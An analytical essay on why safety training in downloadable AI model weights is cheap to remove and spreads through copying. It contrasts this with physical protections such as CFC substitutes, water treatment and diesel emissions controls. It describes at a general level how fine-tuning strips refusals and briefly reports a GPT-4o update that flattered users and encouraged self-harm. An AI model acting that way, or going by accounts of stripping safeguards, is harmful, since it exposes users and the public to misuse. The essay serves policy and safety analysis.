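# Copyable model weights and the durability of AI safeguards, compared with protections built into physical capital

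## Model weights, safety training and lock-in

Model weights are the numbers, stored in files, that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Some developers keep these files private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Both kinds of developer usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before the public can use it. A comparison with ordinary equipment helps to show how hard it is to make that training last once anyone can change the weights.

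Some refrigerators are designed around a substitute for the gases that damage the ozone layer. An owner who wanted the old gas back would have to find some and pay a technician to refit the machine, and this would change only that one refrigerator. By contrast, when a developer trains a downloadable language model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, the refusals exist only as a pattern in the numbers in the model's file. Anyone who has the file can change those numbers with some further training and post the result, and everyone who downloads the new copy gets a model that no longer refuses.

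The contrast supports an argument in four steps:

1. A protection lasts when removing it is costly for each unit that carries it.
2. Safety behaviour in released weights is cheap to remove.
3. One removal serves everyone, because anyone can copy the altered weights.
4. So safeguards in released weights lack the durability of protections built into physical equipment.

A protection can be lasting without being impossible to remove. A stubborn owner can refit a refrigerator, for example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small set of examples) can undo any AI model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removal onerous. The comparison therefore depends on how much time, effort and money removal takes, and the UK AI Security Institute describes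 removing safeguards from released models as quick and cheap.

Copying then spreads the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can put a compromised model in front of many users. The Chinese developer Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open models itself, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the problem. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of released text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

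A single failure also matters more for model weights than for equipment that can run on ozone-depleting gas. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas that escapes, so a handful of owners who go back to the old gas do little harm. But a person who wants help with an attack needs only one copy of a model whose safeguards have been removed.

The main reply to the argument is that, even if all this is true of the files, protection can come from outside them. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running a large model takes chips. Tse and colleagues themselves note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Many capable models also never leave their provider's machines, where users can reach them only through an operator.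 If the reply is right, the conclusion holds for safeguards inside released weights, but other safeguards could last wherever someone controls the hardware or the service.

How reassuring that is depends partly on how far the released models trail the rest, and the gap is short. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. If those gaps hold, within about a year a stripped model (a copy without its safety training) will be able to do most of what a well-guarded model can do today.

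### Weights and the training that sets them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. An input such as a question enters the first layer as a set of numbers, each later layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the model's output with what the training calls for and, where the output falls short, adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. After enough rounds the weights hold whatever the model has learned, and no separate part of the weight file is reserved for safety.

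Pretraining, the first stage, uses the most computing power. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and use billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to refuse anything.

Developers then refine the base model in a stage called post-training. They may train it on examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the rest. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. It adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, using far less data and computing power than pretraining.

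Fine-tuning repeats the same operation on a finished model, and it can cost very little compared with the original training. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000, excluding pretraining.

The order of these stages largely explains why safety training is fragile. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, as Casper and colleagues note from several studies, and that knowledge is hard to remove. Safety training mostly changes what a model does with it. It seems to follow that a person who undoes the refusals does not need to teach the model anything about weapons or hacking that it already learned during pretraining.

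Fine-tuning, which people use to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, can also strip out refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on benign and commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety behaviour. A clinic that adapts a model to its own records could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, whereas rearranging a refrigerator's shelves does not remove its built-in protection.

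### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most releases leave out the training code and data. A hosted model's weights stay with its provider, and users can reach the model only through a service such as a chat application or a programming interface.

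Some providers offer a middle option between these two, letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, as OpenAI has done for GPT-5. Safety training can fail here too. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the experiments showing how fine-tuning brings out harmful behaviour used such services. But the altered model stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it and switch it off.

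Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights it has published. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. The same year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues record more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have recalled the copies already on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

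Websites that distribute models can still remove a harmful one. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can usually find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

The distinction between hosted and open-weight models holds only while providers keep their weights secret. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could strip its safeguards just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and would probably have a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

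### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A chatbot is a system that contains one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Safety training builds some of the system's protections into the model's weights. The others are external safeguards: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans.

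Providers of hosted models combine these protections, so a filter may catch a request that gets past the model's own refusals. People who craft their prompts carefully still get through at a high rate, but the provider can see at least some of these attempts and can change the filter for all users the next day.

Downloaded model weights carry only the safeguards built into them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable for people who want them, but other users can leave the filter out without any fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that users can "trivially" disable external safeguards on open models. Downloaders also have no account to ban, and nobody monitors their use.

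Users of open models can also avoid labels on AI-generated content. A provider can add a hidden mark to every image or text its service produces, but someone who runs an open model at home can skip that step. If the developer has trained the mark into the weights, Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove it.

Open-weight models rely almost entirely on safety training as a safeguard, while hosted models use it alongside others.

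### Lock-in and path dependence

Economists and energy researchers use the term "lock-in" for when a technology or practice persists, even though people know of a better one, because switching would cost more than those who could switch are willing to pay. Lock-in results from path dependence, a process in which early events, some of them accidental, make some options cheaper later and others more expensive.

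Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied both ideas to fossil fuels and named the condition. One of his examples is the petrol engine, which in 1885 looked like the least promising way to drive a carriage because it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electricity. But petrol happened to be a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, steam cars lost their water supply when horse troughs closed, a petrol car won a race in 1895, and the carmaker Olds switched to petrol engines. This early lead then reinforced itself. Larger output lowered the cost of each car, makers improved with practice, buyers grew confident that the technology would stay, and a network of roads and service stations grew up around it. Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

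Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, sorted the later research into three kinds of lock-in:

- Infrastructure and technology. A coal-fired power station can run for more than fifty years, and its owner has already paid for it. One assessment that they review found that it could take a tax of up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide to make early replacement worthwhile. For petrol and diesel cars the figure was above $1,000.
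- Institutions. Laws, subsidies and agencies also resist change, and here the resistance is often deliberate, because those who benefit from a rule design it to outlast them.
- Habits. People repeat what they did yesterday until something interrupts them. In a study of 14,000 residents of Brussels, those who had recently moved house were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than those who had stayed put for more than three years.

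Each kind strengthens the others. The tax figures in the first entry are useful beyond climate policy because they measure a lock-in's strength by the price of getting out of it. A safeguard's strength can be measured in the same way by its removal cost, which is what someone must spend to disable it, including any expected penalty.

Nearly all of this research treats lock-in as a problem. In *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023) reviewed work in eight fields and found that authors typically present lock-in as negative and intractable, although it can also entrench policies and technologies that people want. Seto and colleagues call lock-in "normatively neutral", and their examples of beneficial lock-in include the substitutes for ozone-depleting gases, which turned out cheaper than the originals. Lock-in helps keep this protection in place in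 refrigerators, just as it keeps coal plants running.

Released weights have very little of the first kind of lock-in. A person who strips the refusals from a file abandons no machinery, writes off no investment, and can keep the original file. Institutions can still restrain people to some extent through licences, distribution platforms' rules and the law, at least when those people can be identified. Habit probably has more effect than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so the developer's default may well remain on a great many computers simply because nobody bothered to change it. But habit restrains only people who had no strong wish to remove the safeguard, and Bengio and colleagues are worried about the highly motivated ones.

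## How physical capital keeps protections in place

Anyone who owns a machine with a protection in it can keep the protection or get rid of it. Most owners keep it, and they need not care about the ozone layer or their neighbours' lungs to do so, because leaving the machine alone is often cheaper. An owner who thinks only about money removes a protection when

B > W + pF

where B is what the owner gains from removal (lower running costs, say, or more engine power), W is the cost of the work, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. The product pF is the expected penalty, and the whole right-hand side is the removal cost.

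If a supermarket could save $200 over the remaining life of a chiller by going back to a banned gas, but the refit cost $1,500, it would leave the chiller alone even if no inspector ever visited. If the saving were $3,000, only the expected penalty would deter the supermarket. With a fine of $10,000, the authorities would have to catch more than 15% of offenders to make the refit unprofitable on average. Some protections therefore last only as long as they are enforced, and it can be hard to tell which ones until inspections stop.

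The rule leaves out people who obey the law on principle and people who enjoy modifying trucks. It also needs a small adjustment for protections that depend on regular upkeep. To disable these, the owner only has to stop the upkeep, so W is close to zero and B is the money saved.

W tends to be large for physical equipment. The owner pays it for each unit, so refitting 500 chillers costs nearly 500 times as much as refitting one. Parts also have to be compatible, so changing a refrigerator's refrigerant can mean changing its compressor oil and seals too.

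Sunk cost has a less direct effect. An owner can't recover the money already spent on protective equipment by removing it, so that spending is not in itself a reason to keep the equipment. But it also means that B includes only future savings, which may be small for equipment that is already installed and running.

Other features of physical capital raise the chance that violators get caught. A truck has a licence plate and a factory has an address, so inspectors know where to look. When only a few companies make a product, a regulator can watch them instead of their millions of customers, and each company has a large business to lose. Because machines are replaced slowly, a rule that covers only new ones takes decades to reach all the machines in use, but those that comply then keep running for decades without anyone having to choose the protection again.

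### The CFC phase-out

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of ozone-depleting gases, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required a 50% cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

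The CFC industry was small enough for a few companies to shape the outcome. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) follows the largest, DuPont, which in the mid-1970s had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont resisted restrictions in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986. By then its two main CFCs earned little, partly because losing the American aerosol market had left producers with too many plants. The substitutes offered higher margins, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the old gases. Making them required sophisticated chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new investment, which would keep many rivals out.

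No customer would pay that much for a substitute while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. A company that has built an expensive plant to make the substitute also has a reason to want the ban enforced. Governments could therefore count on some of the chemical companies that had opposed earlier rules to support the treaty.

Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners resisted less than the price forecast might suggest, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a new machine. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, they mainly wanted the change to coincide with new product lines and not make existing equipment obsolete. Once they had designed new models around the substitutes, owners of those models had little to gain from switching back, because the saving on gas was small compared with the price of a refit. The protection therefore held with hardly any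 policing of households.

Members of the treaty also restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with those substances. A manufacturer therefore could not count on moving to a non-member country and selling its products back to members.

Scholars still disagree about whether the treaty led to the CFC substitutes or the substitutes made the treaty possible. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that progress on alternatives made agreement politically easy. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much more credit to regulation for setting off the innovation that followed. If Pielke is right, the CFC case may be a poor guide to protections where no cheap alternative is available, whereas Parson's account implies that a rule can prompt the development of the equipment that later keeps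 it in place.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. It compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Mentions of the 14 molecules were low and flat before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. The treaty then appears to have raised patents by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which weighted the comparison group to match the earlier trend, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

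Patent filings for substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that if companies had developed substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty to file, filings would have jumped immediately after the signing, because competitors were working on related chemicals and any delay risked losing the patent. Patents on molecules that never went into consumer products rose about as much as the rest, so consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation.

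The evidence favours Parson, though it partly supports Pielke. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, and DuPont had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, all of them too toxic or too costly. The company then stopped funding the research because it saw no market. In 1987 nobody yet knew how to make the substitutes at scale, whether they were safe, or how to adapt equipment to them. The patent counts show that work on these problems grew after the treaty, but they cannot cleanly separate the treaty's effect from that of DuPont's change of position a year earlier. The two methods also give such different results that the size of the effect remains uncertain.

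Protections were harder to keep in place for insulating foam than for refrigerators. A foam maker adds fresh gas to every batch, so a cheaper gas saves money every day, and going back to it requires little new equipment. Here B is large and W is small, so only the expected penalty deters foam makers from switching back. The substitutes were evidently not cheaper for every factory, although Seto and colleagues say they turned out cheaper than the originals.

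The worldwide ban on producing CFCs for uses such as foam took full effect in 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They concluded that somebody was probably making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

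The Chinese government stepped up inspections and penalties, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their level before the rise. These measures worked because scientists in other countries can detect the gas in air samples, and because making it requires a chemical plant. Even so, scientists did not publish the increase until about six years after it began.

### Drinking-water treatment

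Around the start of the twentieth century, American cities began filtering their drinking water through sand and adding chlorine, which kills bacteria. A treatment plant protects everyone it supplies, and a household that wanted untreated water would have to find its own source. Cities have rarely gone back to untreated water.

Economists disagree about how many lives clean water saved. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, studied 13 cities from 1900 to 1936 and credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three quarters of the fall in infant mortality. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities up to 1940 and found that filtration reduced typhoid deaths and, modestly, infant deaths, but explained little of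 the overall decline. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, found an intermediate effect in Massachusetts, where safe water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in child mortality from 1880 to 1920. The largest estimate therefore looks too high as a general figure, although the benefit against typhoid is not in doubt.

Flint, Michigan, lost part of this protection in 2014 without losing any equipment. For decades the city had bought treated water from Detroit, which contained a phosphate that helps form a coating inside pipes and keeps lead from dissolving. In April 2014 the city, under a state-appointed emergency manager, began treating water from the Flint River at its own plant and did not add the phosphate. The coating broke down, and lead from old pipes entered the water. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking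 Water Crisis* (Hanna-Attisha et al., 2016) found that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%.

By a widely quoted estimate, the phosphate would have cost about $100 a day. That is tiny for a city, but the expected penalty for leaving it out was also small, because the state regulator that should have insisted on the treatment had told Flint it could wait and monitor the water first. Nobody had to dig up a pipe or dismantle a filter to remove the protection, because the coating lasted only as long as somebody kept the water's chemistry right.

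Residents complained about the water within weeks of the switch, but Flint did not return to Detroit's supply until October 2015. A central plant is cheap to run per household and easy to inspect, but one decision there exposed a city of nearly 100,000 people to unsafe water. Restoring the phosphate did not immediately repair the pipes.

### Diesel pickup trucks

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. US law requires manufacturers to control both, so a modern diesel pickup has exhaust filters and catalysts, a system that sends some exhaust back through the engine, and software that runs and monitors these parts. The law also forbids anyone to disable these controls or sell products that do so, which regulators call "defeat devices".

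Many owners of diesel pickups disable the emissions controls, some to avoid maintenance costs and others to get more power or better fuel economy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates, from the agency's own case files, that owners stripped all the emissions controls from 557,478 pickups between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15% of the 3.8 million registered diesel pickups in the relevant weight classes that had originally been certified with such controls. In tests, a fully stripped truck emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides as an intact one. The EPA estimated that the lifetime effect was equivalent to putting more than nine million extra trucks on the road.

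The agency based its estimate of half a million trucks on sales of the software that owners need for a full removal, not on inspections, and assumed that each sale meant one stripped truck. The assumption is reasonable because sellers usually lock a copy to one vehicle's identification number, presumably so that customers cannot share it. The EPA identified 57 product lines and had sales data from the manufacturer for 18 of them. For another 27 it had figures only from distributors, so it guessed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales, depending on how many other distributors carried the product, and scaled them up. It had no data for the remaining 12.

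Recorded sales account for 352,109 trucks, or 9% of the certified fleet. The other 205,369 come from the scaling, so they are much less certain. The recorded figure could be slightly too high if some buyers never installed the software.

Still, the total is better read as a minimum, and the EPA itself declined to call it a national estimate. It covers only products that turned up in investigations, and it leaves out the 12 lines without data. It also excludes larger trucks, lighter pickups and vehicles whose owners reprogrammed the engine but kept the filters in place. Some of the trade operates in secret and keeps few records. The sales that the EPA could trace reached all fifty states and about 83% of counties.

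The slow replacement of trucks gave little protection here, because about half of them had lost their controls by age three, with most of their working lives still ahead.

#### The copyable part

A diesel filter, like a refrigerator's compressor, is a bulky physical part, but its durability as a protection depends partly on software. The truck's software monitors the exhaust system and warns the driver when something is wrong, so an owner who removes the filter almost always needs to change the software as well. Sellers offer replacement files that do this and switch off the warning light.

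The hard part of removal is therefore writing a file that works for a given engine, which a seller needs to do only once for each model. An ordinary garage can do the remaining hardware work. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, describes a business whose owner worked from home. The business disabled the monitoring software on trucks across the country by remote connection, charged up to $4,500 per truck and brought in $4.3 million in two years.

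Even in this trade, removal happened one truck at a time. Each customer needed a vehicle, a licensed copy of the file and usually some time with a mechanic, and the sellers' own locks kept copies from spreading freely. Despite these limits, more than half a million trucks lost their controls.

#### Enforcement up to 2026

Individual owners have never had much to fear from the federal government. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for an individual was $4,819 for each act of tampering. If the EPA had fined one in every thousand offending owners the full amount, the expected penalty would have been less than $5 per truck. But the agency concentrated on manufacturers, sellers and repair shops, because one case against them can prevent thousands of removals. The EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, a summary of its 2020 to 2023 campaign, reports 172 completed civil cases with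 $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases that led to a total of 54 months in jail.

Fines of this size may not outweigh the profits. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) gives the penalties in several criminal cases. One man, linked to over 250,000 devices, and his company faced $10 million in civil and criminal penalties, or less than $40 per device. Another man received four months in prison and, with his retail businesses, a $1 million fine, after one of his companies took in $14 million in less than two years. A seller can treat a fine as a cost of doing business more easily than a prison sentence.

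The threat of prison has now largely gone. In January 2026, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases, CBS News reported in *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order affected more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The department had adopted a defendant's argument on appeal that tampering with the monitoring software could only be a civil offence. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, but the agency stopped its criminal investigations too. In July, President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences. On 3 December, ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026) listed nine more people pardoned for violating the Clean Air Act, the federal air pollution law, including the shop owner who had made the argument on appeal.

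Tampering is still illegal. The National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) reports that the Justice Department says it will continue civil cases, and that many states have their own bans, which several are enforcing more strictly. Federal prosecutors also have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute sellers for what they do today. The level of future civil enforcement is less certain, because staff cuts and fewer referrals from the EPA may already have reduced the number of cases in 2025.

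In June 2026 the White House memorandum *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. Restoring a vehicle in this way does not include removing its emissions controls. The law firm analysis *Freedom to Fix* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) concludes that the memorandum and the EPA guidance that followed add little to a policy dating from 1974.

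An EPA proposal from July 2026 to end certain power cuts in diesel trucks could matter more. Many of these trucks inject a fluid into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides, and the driver has to keep refilling the tank. If it runs dry, the truck's software cuts engine power. In the terms of the rule, this penalty is nearly certain and needs no inspector, at least for drivers who have not replaced the software.

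In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups object that drivers would then have little reason to buy the fluid. They calculate that if only 2% of heavy trucks on the road ran without it, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy trucks between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. The groups oppose the proposal, and they chose the 2% as an illustration, not a forecast of what drivers would do. In mid-November, Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) described the changes as still under review.

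### What physical durability consists of

Physical durability in the strict sense means that W exceeds B, so an owner who fears no penalty still leaves the protection in place. Refrigerators designed around substitute gases come closest to this. The other examples also involve heavy equipment, but in each case someone could get around the protection by changing something cheap. The foam makers changed the gas they bought, Flint left out a chemical, and truck owners installed a file. It makes sense to judge a protection by the cheapest change that defeats it, not by the cost of the equipment around it.

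Where that change is cheap, the protection needs someone to keep paying for upkeep or punishing removal, and how well this works depends partly on the physical setting. Atmospheric monitoring exposed the CFC-11 producers even though they hid their factories, and a government could then close a limited number of plants. Truck owners were harder for the EPA to police, so it took action against the sellers. Neither approach had to catch every offender to be useful, because halving the number of offenders removes much of the harm.

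Enforcement can also disappear much faster than equipment. The Justice Department ended criminal prosecutions with one memo, but the trucks on the road that day, stripped or intact, may run for another twenty years. Even after the penalty falls, an intact truck keeps its filter until its owner finds a seller, pays for the file and has the work done. Physical capital still imposes that effort and expense when enforcement fails.

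## How copying changes the economics of removal

Every owner who wants the emissions controls removed from a diesel truck has to pay for the work, even if many others have already paid for the same work on their trucks. With a downloadable AI model, one person can remove the safeguards and post the result, and everyone else can download the modified model without repeating the work.

### The cost per user

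Suppose that stripping a model costs F once, that each copy of the result costs c to obtain, and that N people use it. (F now stands for this one-time cost, not for the penalty in the rule about equipment owners.) The average cost per user is

F/N + c

As N grows, F/N shrinks towards zero and the cost per user falls towards c. Equipment owners get no such discount.

The table compares a model that costs $20,000 to strip of its safeguards and $2 to copy with a chiller that costs $1,500 to refit. All the figures are illustrative.

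| Number of users | Stripped model, cost per user | Refitted chiller, cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,002 | $1,500 |
| 100 | $202 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $4 | $1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.02 | $1,500 |

For a single user the refit is much cheaper, but with 14 or more users the stripped model costs less per head.

A stronger safeguard raises F, the one-time cost of stripping the model, but this makes little difference to people who later use a copy. If F were ten times as high, the cost per user at a million users would rise from $2.02 to $2.20. A stronger safeguard therefore helps mainly if it deters everyone from being the first to strip the model.

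The average also obscures how the cost is divided. Usually one person bears all of F and the others pay only c, so the safeguard fails as soon as removal is worth F to anyone. The reward need not be money. In *Copyright and DRM*, a textbook chapter on the history of copy protection, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) recounts that when software companies began to copy-protect their programs, many hobbyists removed the protection for sport and competed to post unprotected versions first.

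A copy of a model is useless without hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers may be unable to use an open-weight model that needs a lot of computing power, and the same must be true of many criminals. But they would need that hardware for the original model too, so the cost of hardware limits who can use the model but doesn't specifically protect the safeguards.

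### The least cautious holder

An owner who removes a protection from a refrigerator changes only that refrigerator, but if one person removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified weights, everyone else can use them without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

Suppose that n people hold a model's weights and have the skill to strip them, and that each of them does so and publishes the result with probability p. (In the rule for equipment, p was the chance of getting caught.) The chance that one particular person refrains is 1 - p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 - p)^n. The probability that at least one stripped copy exists is therefore

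1 - (1 - p)^n

If each capable holder of the weights independently has a 0.1% chance of removing the safeguards and sharing the result, the probability that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 holders, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99.99% with 10,000.

Persuading holders not to publish the weights has a limited effect when there are many of them. If a campaign cut p, each holder's probability of publishing, to a tenth of its former level, the probability that at least one of 10,000 holders would publish would still be 63%. Bringing that below 5% would require a p of no more than about 1 in 195,000. Reducing the number of holders works better. If a developer gave the weights to only 20 outside laboratories, the probability would be about 2% at the original p.

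The formula assumes that the holders act independently, but in practice they share laws, tools and online communities. If the 10,000 holders belonged to 100 groups whose members always acted alike, there would be only 100 separate decisions, and the probability would fall to about 10%. A technical obstacle can also stop everyone at once. If there were a 20% chance that nobody could defeat a new safeguard, the probability of a stripped copy could not exceed 80%, however many people tried.

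The formula also understates the chance of at least one publication because it gives every holder the same p. For a given average p, that chance is higher when holders differ, because a single holder who is certain to publish makes publication certain regardless of the others.

Nobody knows the values of n and p. For current models this hardly matters, because people have already made thousands of fine-tuned versions without safeguards. The calculation is more useful for judging a future safeguard that is hard to remove, because it shows that the safeguard must withstand the most determined capable person rather than the typical one.

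### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer who discovers a fault in a model might want to withdraw it. OpenAI could do this with its faulty GPT-4o update but could not have done it with gpt-oss-120b because, as Casper and colleagues point out, there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

A seller who controls a customer's device can sometimes delete a file the customer has bought. Anderson notes that Amazon once deleted an edition of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindles because of a dispute over it. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable access to the computers that hold it.

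Customers who are attached to a hosted model can make withdrawing it commercially awkward for the provider, even when it is technically easy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it initially decided to retire GPT-4o, but a public outcry quickly led the company to offer the older model again, as Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation*.

Publishing a safer version of a model leaves the earlier versions available. Most people will probably switch if the new one is better, but someone who wants help with an attack can choose among all the versions ever released and will pick whichever is most useful and least guarded. Each new release only adds to those options. A licence could require users to update, but it would restrain only people who respect licences or fear a lawsuit.

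Users of ordinary software have a stronger reason to keep it up to date than users of a copied model do. Anderson writes that after Microsoft began issuing monthly security fixes in 2003, it made no sense for companies to run unlicensed copies. A model on a private computer can keep answering questions without such fixes.

An old model can become more dangerous after its release. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that safety improvements do not reach earlier models, while people keep finding easier ways around the safeguards those models have. Frettoli adds that as models become cheaper to run and adapt, more people may be able to exploit some old ones. Both arguments are speculative about how large the danger is. Old models also fall behind the models that defenders use, which matters for some threats but not others.

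### Break once, run everywhere

Companies that sold software, music and films faced this problem long before AI developers did. Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft set out the logic in the early 2000s in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assumed that some fraction of users will defeat the copy protection on any mass-market product, that people will copy things they find interesting, and that fast connections link them. These assumptions imply that popular material will leak and spread. Copying physical goods, by contrast, was usually uneconomic on a small scale, and the police could stop it on a large scale.

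Engineers called the resulting weakness "break once, run everywhere". Sometimes the method of attack spreads. If every DVD player relies on the same secret, anyone who learns it can unlock every disc. A designer can prevent this by giving each machine its own key, so that breaking into one machine does not reveal the keys to the others.

Separate keys do not help when the protected material is the same on every machine, because a person who extracts a film from one player can share the film itself. Biddle (2002) conceded this in *Re: Cryptogram*, a mailing-list message about Microsoft's plan to protect data with keys built into personal computers. A model stripped of its safeguards can be shared in the same way, so even if a developer locked each customer's copy differently, one unlocked copy would serve everybody.

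According to Anderson's history, software companies from the 1980s tried plug-in hardware keys, specially altered disks and checks on the computer's identity. Hobbyists defeated most of these, and even paying customers often used the unprotected versions because they were more reliable and easier to back up. Most makers of mass-market programs eventually gave up on technical protection and took legal action against companies instead, since suing individuals over a few dollars was not worthwhile.

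Music was naturally protected for a while because CD files were too large to send over a slow connection. The MP3 format then shrank a song to a few megabytes, which sharply reduced c in the formula. By 1998, MP3 files made up about 40% of the network traffic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Napster, a service that helped people find songs on each other's computers, attracted tens of millions of users before lawsuits closed it in 2002, and its successors had no central index for a court to shut down. The music industry filed tens of thousands of suits against individuals, and in 2007 a jury ordered one woman to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

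Film studios insisted on encrypting DVDs, which manufacturers introduced in 1996. A Norwegian teenager wrote a program that broke the encryption. When lawyers won injunctions against people who had posted the program online, others printed its code on T-shirts and put it in songs, so the attempt to suppress it spread it further. DVDs still made the studios a lot of money, partly because sending a film over a home connection took hours.

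Satellite television companies did better at keeping control. Their customers needed a smartcard to unscramble the picture, and pirates sold forged cards. By mid-1995 the British broadcaster Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to them. But a broadcaster keeps sending its signal, so it can change what a card must do to decode it. Operators sent out instructions that only genuine cards could carry out. Later they put secret algorithms into the chips, which left only a handful of laboratories able to copy them. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the main pirates to court. In effect, the companies reduced both n and p, and they could tolerate some failures because each forged card eventually stopped working.

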